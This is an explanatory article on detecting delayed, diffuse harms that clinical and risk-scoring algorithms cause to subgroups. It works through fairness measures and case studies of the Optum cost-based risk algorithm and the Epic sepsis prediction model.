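# Detecting harms from AI systems that appear only in subgroup outcomes long after deployment

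## What delayed and diffuse harms are, and how they are measured

A diffuse harm slightly raises the rate of a bad outcome across many people, so nobody can trace any single case to its cause. AI systems that help decide who gets a medical test, a loan or extra care can cause such harm. It may fall mostly on one subgroup, a part of the affected population that shares one or more traits, such as race, age, language or illness. The outcome often appears months or years after the system's output. Detecting these harms therefore involves comparing outcome rates between groups, using methods largely from epidemiology, drug safety and the statistics of medical tests.

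In a hypothetical case, a hospital network uses a tool that reads patients' records and flags some patients for a kidney test. It screens 100,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B. Over the next three years, 12,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B turn out to have had early kidney disease. The tool missed 30% of these cases in group A and 40% in group B. At group A's miss rate, it would have missed 300 people in group B instead of 400, so 100 more people lost their chance of early treatment because of the difference.

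One doctor in the network might have 1,100 of these patients, in the same proportions. On average, ten of her group B patients have the disease, and the tool misses four of them instead of three. The harm in her practice is one extra missed case, and she cannot tell which of the four it is. Keeping count would not help her much, because a tool with a 30% miss rate in both groups would, by chance, miss four or more out of ten in about 35% of practices like hers. Each patient knows only their own result. The network's managers have all the data, but if they look at the overall miss rate, they see 30.8% (4,000 of 13,000 cases) instead of 30.0%.

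### Delay, diffuseness and concentration

Three features hide the harm in this example, and a real case may have only one or two of them.

Delay is the simplest problem. The network learns who had kidney disease only when people fall ill or happen to get a test for some other reason. Pre-release testing has to finish before then, so developers test on old records or against something they can measure sooner. In breast screening, for example, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the standard way or with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that the investigators could first report how many cancers each method found. Figures for cancers that surfaced between screening rounds had to wait for the completed trial. They were reassuring, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but none of the trial's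 analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. Delay also makes user complaints less likely to reveal harm. A patient who falls ill three years later is unlikely to connect the illness with a flag that never appeared, and may not know that a tool was involved. Incident review, where an organization investigates after something goes wrong, cannot begin on the day of the error because there is no visible harm to prompt it.

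A harm is more diffuse when the outcome it adds to is already common. The painkiller rofecoxib, which more than 80 million people took between 1999 and 2004, is a well-documented example from medicine. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analyzed British family doctors' records. Patients currently taking the drug had an 18% higher rate of first heart attack, stroke or heart failure than patients who had stopped. A second design, which compared each patient's last three months before the event with the same patient's earlier months, put the increase at 83%, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. At the lower figure, if the drug caused the whole excess, it accounted for about 15 in every 100 such events among current users. The other 85 would have happened anyway, in people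 whose average age was about 74, and a patient's medical record doesn't show whether the drug caused the event.

A pre-release trial is usually too small to distinguish a rise like that from chance (it lacks statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists). Complaints are little better for detecting it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide for drug-safety analysts, recommends using individual reports for rare events with a strong link to drugs, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome. It recommends healthcare databases for heart disease and cancer, which are common even among people who don't take the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues calculate that patient records could have revealed rofecoxib's effect two to three years after launch, depending on the study design, but the drug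 stayed on the market for more than five years.

Incident review misses diffuse harm because it examines cases one at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents. European financial rules do require firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. Even such a rule would do little for the kidney patients, because nobody would log a missed case as an incident when the tool is already known to miss 30% of cases. Public databases have the same limitation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two that define an incident as a single event, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method probably undercounts harms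 that build up slowly.

The 30.8% figure concealed that the harm was concentrated in one subgroup. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average performance of clinical AI can mask a decline for particular patients. A pre-release test whose sample mirrors the population has the same weakness, because a test set with 1,300 true cases would contain only 100 from group B. The tester would also have to think of checking group B, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) observes that it is not necessarily obvious which subgroups will matter. It adds that people who are harmed cannot tell an isolated mistake from a pattern of discrimination without knowing what happened to others. Groups also differ in how readily they report harm, so a lack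 of reports from one group is weak evidence that it is doing fine.

Incident review depends on someone noticing a harm and reporting it, and a small or poor group may have nobody to do so. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a harm reaches a public database only if someone detects it, attributes it to an AI system, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and counts it as within scope. As an example of a harm that never reaches one, the paper describes a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

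Reports of harm give only the numerator of a harm rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often or people may be reporting more. Finding harm to a subgroup requires a harm rate for each group, and few organizations plan to calculate one. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic sepsis model before outside researchers counted the sepsis cases it missed. Monitoring methods are also still at an early stage, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST.

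### The basic measures

To compare groups, an auditor needs the tool's output for each person and an outcome label, which is the recorded event used to judge that output. For the kidney tool, the label is a diagnosis of kidney disease within three years. A label rarely matches the actual outcome exactly, since some people have a disease that nobody diagnoses. A recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters is called a proxy. The Optum risk algorithm, for example, used health spending as a proxy for health need. For now, suppose the label is perfect and the kidney tool gives only two scores, a 30% risk, which triggers a flag, and a 5% risk, which does not.

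| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged (score 30%) | 28,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases among the flagged | 8,400 | 600 |
| Not flagged (score 5%) | 72,000 | 8,000 |
| True cases among the unflagged | 3,600 | 400 |

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in a group, regardless of the tool's output. It is 12% in group A (12,000 of 100,000) and 10% in group B.

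Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, which is 70% in group A (8,400 of 12,000) and 60% in group B (600 of 1,000). The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it is 30% in both groups (8,400 of 28,000 and 600 of 2,000). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that sensitivity is measured backward in time from the eventual outcome, while positive predictive value is measured forward from the flag. Here, flagged patients in both groups are equally likely to be sick, but sick patients in group B are less likely to be flagged than those in group A.

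Another measure is the false-positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the tool flags. It is 22% in group A (19,600 of 88,000) and 16% in group B (1,400 of 9,000).

A tool is calibrated when the risk it predicts matches the observed rate among people who got that prediction. This tool is perfectly calibrated for both groups, because in each group exactly 30% of people with a score of 30% had the disease, and exactly 5% of people with a score of 5% did.

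AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In group A, the case scores higher 54% of the time and ties 39% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.54 plus half of 0.39, or about 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.72 for group B.

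AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it can be high even when the scores are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged. In their example, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. AUROC can also be similar across groups when calibration is not. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, AUROC was close to equal across sex, rural residence and unstable housing, but calibration error often differed by more than 20% for sex and housing. A correction that improved overall calibration widened those gaps.

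### When the measures disagree

The kidney tool's auditor finds that calibration and positive predictive value are identical across the groups, and AUROC is nearly so. But sensitivity is ten points lower for group B, and the false-positive rate is almost seven points higher for group A, so more of group A's healthy members have needless tests. Because these measures differ, the vendor can truthfully call the tool equally accurate for everyone even when group B patients are right that it works less well for them.

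Much of this follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier, where *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FPR the false-positive rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

With the kidney figures, it gives 22% for group A and 16% for group B, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, sensitivity and the false-positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups unless the classifier is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. A calibrated score can have the same average for true cases in both groups, and the same average for non-cases, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. (In the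 kidney example, true cases average 22.5% in group A and 20% in group B.) They also show that all the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalyzed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both were right. Because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. This explanation relies on the recorded rates, though,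 and if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, part of the gap between those rates comes from how reoffending is measured.

These theorems show that some difference between the groups must exist, but they don't determine its size or which group is worse off, so they don't excuse every gap an auditor finds. A better tool could reach 70% sensitivity in group B at the same 30% positive predictive value (PPV), with a false-positive rate of 18% there compared with 22% in group A. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes another way around the conflict: keep the scores calibrated and require equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions. PPV would then differ between the groups. If group B had group A's error rates, a flag in group B would be right 26% of the time instead of 30%.

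The auditor must say which difference counts as harm, and that depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It prioritizes calibration for a score that a physician reads against one fixed threshold. By that reasoning, the kidney tool's harm is the ten-point gap in miss rates, since a false alarm leads to one extra test, while a missed patient can lose years of treatment. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a measure a policy choice, and Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, advise clinicians to look for an explicit reason behind it. The auditor should write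 that reason down before seeing any results, because with this many measures available, almost any system will look fair on one and unfair on another.

### The order of the work

The auditor has to choose the outcome and its measure first, because every later step depends on counting that outcome. She then has to find out who belongs to which group, which the records may not show. Only then can she work out how many cases the comparison needs and how long they will take to collect (the kidney network has just 1,000 in group B after three years). She also has to deal with data that the tool has altered. Flagged people get tested and diagnosed, while some unflagged people stay ill without a diagnosis, so the recorded miss rate will be lower than the true one. Once the data are usable, she can monitor over time as patients, clinical practice and the tool change. Before the first warning, the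 network also needs to decide who will investigate it and who has the authority to change the tool or switch it off.

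## Choosing the outcome to check: the Optum risk algorithm

An audit can find harm only in the outcomes it measures. Health systems across the US used an algorithm whose risk scores predicted later medical spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the same scores with how ill patients were, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

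The algorithm helped choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally, a hospital would pick the patients whose health the program would improve most, but that requires estimating how each patient would do with and without it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so developers only have to predict need, which is simpler.

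No database records future health need, so the developer used future spending as a proxy. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing because it summarizes many health needs in one number and is available in many datasets without any cleaning. The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for enrollment. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background data and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

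The paper names neither the algorithm nor its maker. Tech Brew's *New Research Finds "Significant Racial Bias" in Commonly-Used Healthcare Algorithm* (2019) reported that the Washington Post had identified the maker as Optum, a health services company owned by UnitedHealth Group. On October 25, 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators sent UnitedHealth's chief executive a letter that named the product as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth's public reply also used that name.

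### What the researchers had

Commercial algorithms are usually secret, so outside researchers often have to guess how they work. Obermeyer and his co-authors worked with a large academic hospital that used the Optum algorithm, so they had its scores, its input data and the quantity it predicted. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished.

The researchers studied the hospital's primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were covered by risk-based contracts, which make the hospital bear part of the financial risk for the cost of care. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. For each patient-year, the researchers combined the risk score, the costs in that year's insurance claims, and the diagnoses,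 laboratory results and vital signs in the hospital's records.

A headcount by race could not show whether Black patients were getting enough places, because they were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a headcount alone would have suggested that they were getting more than their share.

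### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. They chose this calibration check because the hospital allocated places by score. If the score measures need, two groups with the same score should have the same need.

The first check compared costs for Black and White patients with similar risk scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps are 3% and 4%, so an auditor who checked only cost would have passed the algorithm.

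The researchers then repeated the comparison with illness as the outcome. At the 97th percentile, where enrollment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses depend on what doctors write down, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, they calculated that differences this large imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

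Both results can be true because the two groups received different amounts of care for the same illness. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $1,600 in another. An algorithm correctly predicts costs of $8,000 for one patient from each group, but the first patient has four conditions and the second has five.

In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The paper suggests other causes, including barriers such as transport, work and child care, patients' distrust of the health system,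 and the way doctors treat Black patients. It cites a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. Predicting spending more accurately would not have helped either, because a perfect forecast would reproduce the spending gap.

### Correcting the score

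To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer allocation. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That widely quoted figure overstates what a better algorithm could be expected to do, because the simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows when it assigns a score. A second experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in what they predicted: total costs, "avoidable" costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that flared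 up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

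The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one. The hospital's program would then cover patients responsible for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Avoidable costs are arguably the ones that matter, because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital. The model trained on avoidable costs does better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and illness, and it also selects more Black patients. Predicting total cost was therefore a poor choice even for a hospital that cared only about preventing emergencies.

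The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the algorithm's data and training process but changed its prediction target to an index that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

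### How to choose outcomes for an audit

Auditors can draw a procedure from the study to use on other systems. The first step is to write down what users should learn from the system. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide that grew out of this line of work, recommends doing this before working with the data. Users of the Optum algorithm should learn who needs extra care. Spending is only one possible measure of that need. Others include emergency visits, active chronic conditions, blood pressure and death.

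For each candidate outcome, the auditor asks what has to happen before it enters the records, and whether that is equally likely in every group. With the kidney tool from the previous section, spending on kidney care is recorded only if the patient gets care, and a diagnosis only if a doctor orders a test. An abnormal blood result can turn up when a patient has blood drawn for some other reason, so it depends less on anyone suspecting kidney disease, though the patient still has to see a doctor. Kidney failure is much harder to overlook, but it may come many years later. The outcomes that depend least on access to care are often the slowest to appear, so the auditor has to weigh one problem against the other.

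Outside medicine, official attention can have the same effect as access, as with the arrest records behind the COMPAS dispute. Obermeyer and colleagues give another example: hiring algorithms, which predict supervisors' ratings or past hiring decisions that may themselves be biased. Some outcomes, such as sepsis, also have disputed definitions, and using a system can change others.

Asking whether access to care affects spending could have exposed the problem with the Optum algorithm before its release. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, which was a reason to distrust spending as a measure of need.

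The auditor then tests the system on at least one outcome that it was not trained to predict. Training pushes a model's predictions toward its target, so good calibration on that target is weak evidence of fairness. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including Optum's, by how accurately they predicted cost. That comparison could not have revealed a gap between cost and need.

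A second outcome helps only if its records don't fail in the same way as the first. Specialist visits, for example, would have been a bad choice here because Black patients got fewer of them at the same level of illness. If the two outcomes disagree, the auditor can compare them directly to work out which is more reliable. In this study the decisive evidence was the $1,801 difference in spending between equally ill patients, because it explained how the score could be accurate for cost but not for need.

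Most of this requires no access to the algorithm's code. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) argues that regulators and buyers can judge an algorithm by its outputs alone if the developer states what it is meant to predict. They would test its accuracy on independent data, overall and within protected groups. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.) He also points out that the problem affects more than racial groups, since poorer, rural and less-educated patients face barriers to care too, and a cost-based score will underestimate their needs for the same reason.

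### The maker's response and the limits of the study

Critics objected that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", which is accurate but doesn't answer the objection. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported the company's stronger argument, that the score was one of many data elements for selecting patients and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In the same article, industry analyst Cynthia Burghard asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital had used it.

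The hospital's enrollment records allow a partial test of that defense. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each percentile of the score, at its actual enrollment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile, 26.9% would have been Black. Doctors at this hospital had background data on each patient and the authority to act on it. They still corrected little of the disparity, although doctors at other hospitals may correct more.

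Burghard also objected that the study covered a single academic medical center. The manufacturer's replication found the same pattern in 3.7 million people nationwide, which largely answers the objection for the scores, but not for how other hospitals set their thresholds or how their doctors responded. Neither dataset can show how the algorithm would treat people without insurance, and the main analysis compared only Black and White patients.

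The health measures also depend on access to care. A chronic condition counts only if someone has diagnosed it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the count may miss more of their illness and understate the gap. Laboratory results could overstate the gap if Black patients tend to get tests only once they are quite sick. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, neither error is likely to explain the whole result, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

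The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the program. The study shows that sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White ones, but it doesn't measure how many of those Black patients had a crisis that extra care would have prevented, so the harm to their health remains an inference.

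The hospital already had the records needed to check each score against the following year's illness, yet the first published audit of scores from 2013 came in 2019. The correction has also been slow to spread. Obermeyer told the Senate committee in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". In KFF's podcast interview *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), he discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

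## Testing a deployed model against patient outcomes: the Epic sepsis model

Checking an Optum score takes a year because it predicts the following year's costs. Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, usually develops within hours or days of a patient's arrival, so a hospital can compare a sepsis model's alerts with the outcome as soon as the patient goes home. But hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model from 2018 onward, and a large independent test did not appear until 2021.

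The model runs inside the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Version 1 was a regression formula that combined items such as laboratory results and medications into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. A score at or above a set threshold triggered an alert. Each hospital chose its own threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. An early alert could be valuable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

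Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In its documentation for customers, the company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*). The formula was proprietary, so a hospital that wanted to know more had to test the scores on its own patients.

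### The Michigan test

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the Epic sepsis model's predictions with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged hospitalizations, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

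Most of those 843 patients had little to gain from an alert because they got antibiotics on time anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late or never given, which is one for every 38 hospitalizations it flagged.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and departments and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it, although clinicians miss some cases. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients, but he did not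 think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

The timing of the scores matters just as much. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. An evaluation that includes scores from after the antibiotics were ordered credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage.

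In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations to measure the effect of changing only the time at which they stopped counting scores. They kept the scores and the definition of sepsis the same.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
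| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, when a prediction was no use. The middle row isn't a fair test either, because in 85% of the sepsis hospitalizations, staff had ordered cultures, lactate, fluids or antibiotics before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than chance.

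An earlier cut-off also makes the task harder, because the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and his co-authors built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second cut-off and the third, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop for Epic's model may therefore come from the harder task, and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' decisions. A lactate test is weaker evidence that clinicians suspected sepsis than a course of antibiotics, but when the researchers used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC of Epic's model was still 0.55.

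Evaluations elsewhere also found that alerts came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Version 1 of the model had a sensitivity of 41.5% over the whole hospital encounter but 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, the period Epic recommended. When a patient had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the onset of sepsis half the time. In another evaluation, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds.

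### A general failure, found late

Version 1 of the Epic model performed poorly for patients in general, unlike the Optum algorithm, which predicted its target accurately but was misleading about one group's needs. These studies do not establish that the Epic model missed more sepsis in one racial group than another. Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black, and Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences probably contributed to the poor results. But they did not compare the alert's accuracy between groups, and the model also performed poorly at Michigan, where 80% of patients in Kamran's data were White.

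The better evidence about subgroups is clinical. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Lyons later gave Patel and colleagues the figures for each hospital. AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two hospitals where the model did best, which had sepsis rates of 4% to 5%.

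Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. That is plausible, but they compared hospitals, which differ in many ways besides how many cancer patients they treat. Their result therefore doesn't show how well the model works for a cancer patient compared with someone else on the same ward. A hospital could find that out from its own records, which contain the diagnoses.

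One month of data would have been enough to show that the model was missing most sepsis cases. Michigan recorded about 240 cases a month, which would have put the miss rate at 67%, give or take about six percentage points. The delay in finding this overall failure therefore had little to do with sample size. Many health systems install such tools without checking them locally.

Epic defended version 1 by pointing to patient outcomes. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reported that, according to Epic, a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ended early because the new alerts and the team responding to them were so effective. Epic also said customers had reported a 20.6% reduction in sepsis mortality. It responded similarly to Kamran's study in 2024, telling Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had found benefits for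 patients.

This is a reasonable argument, because even an inaccurate alert can help if it gets a capable team to the bedside sooner. But Epic itself credited people and process as well as technology for the MetroHealth result, so the trial doesn't isolate what the scores contributed. Reported falls in mortality are weaker evidence. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis tend to record more of the mild cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths among 1,000 recorded cases, then starts recording another 250 milder cases, and all of those patients survive. Its sepsis mortality falls from 10% to 8%, even though the same number of patients die.

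### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth, all of which had retrained it. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which kept running in the background. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2 still scored 0.80 to 0.90, so its accuracy depends much less on what doctors have already done.

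False alarms remain common. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because version 2 can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

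The result also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 with its scores hidden from clinicians for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most and the one the hospitals had used to train the model. It was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 under the Medicare-based definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3.

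The mix of patients can matter even more. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

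Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's timing test and concluded that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, that holds for cut-offs at blood cultures and antibiotics, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with a cut-off at the first lactate order. Precision rose with the lactate cut-off, which suggests that it also changed which patients were compared, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

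Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, questioned the practice of giving each hospitalization a single score. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, using version 2 of the model without local retraining. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse would see on a shift. Wong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 in a similar analysis with a 12-hour window, so the lack of retraining may explain part of Tuttle's low figure.

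### Subgroups in the newer data

Wong and colleagues audited the model's fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The AUROC in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and they found no major deviation that pointed to an independent effect of any of the four traits. This is reassuring, but the audit did not compare the share of cases missed at the alert threshold. Tuttle and colleagues reported both, and the two measures gave opposite results for age.

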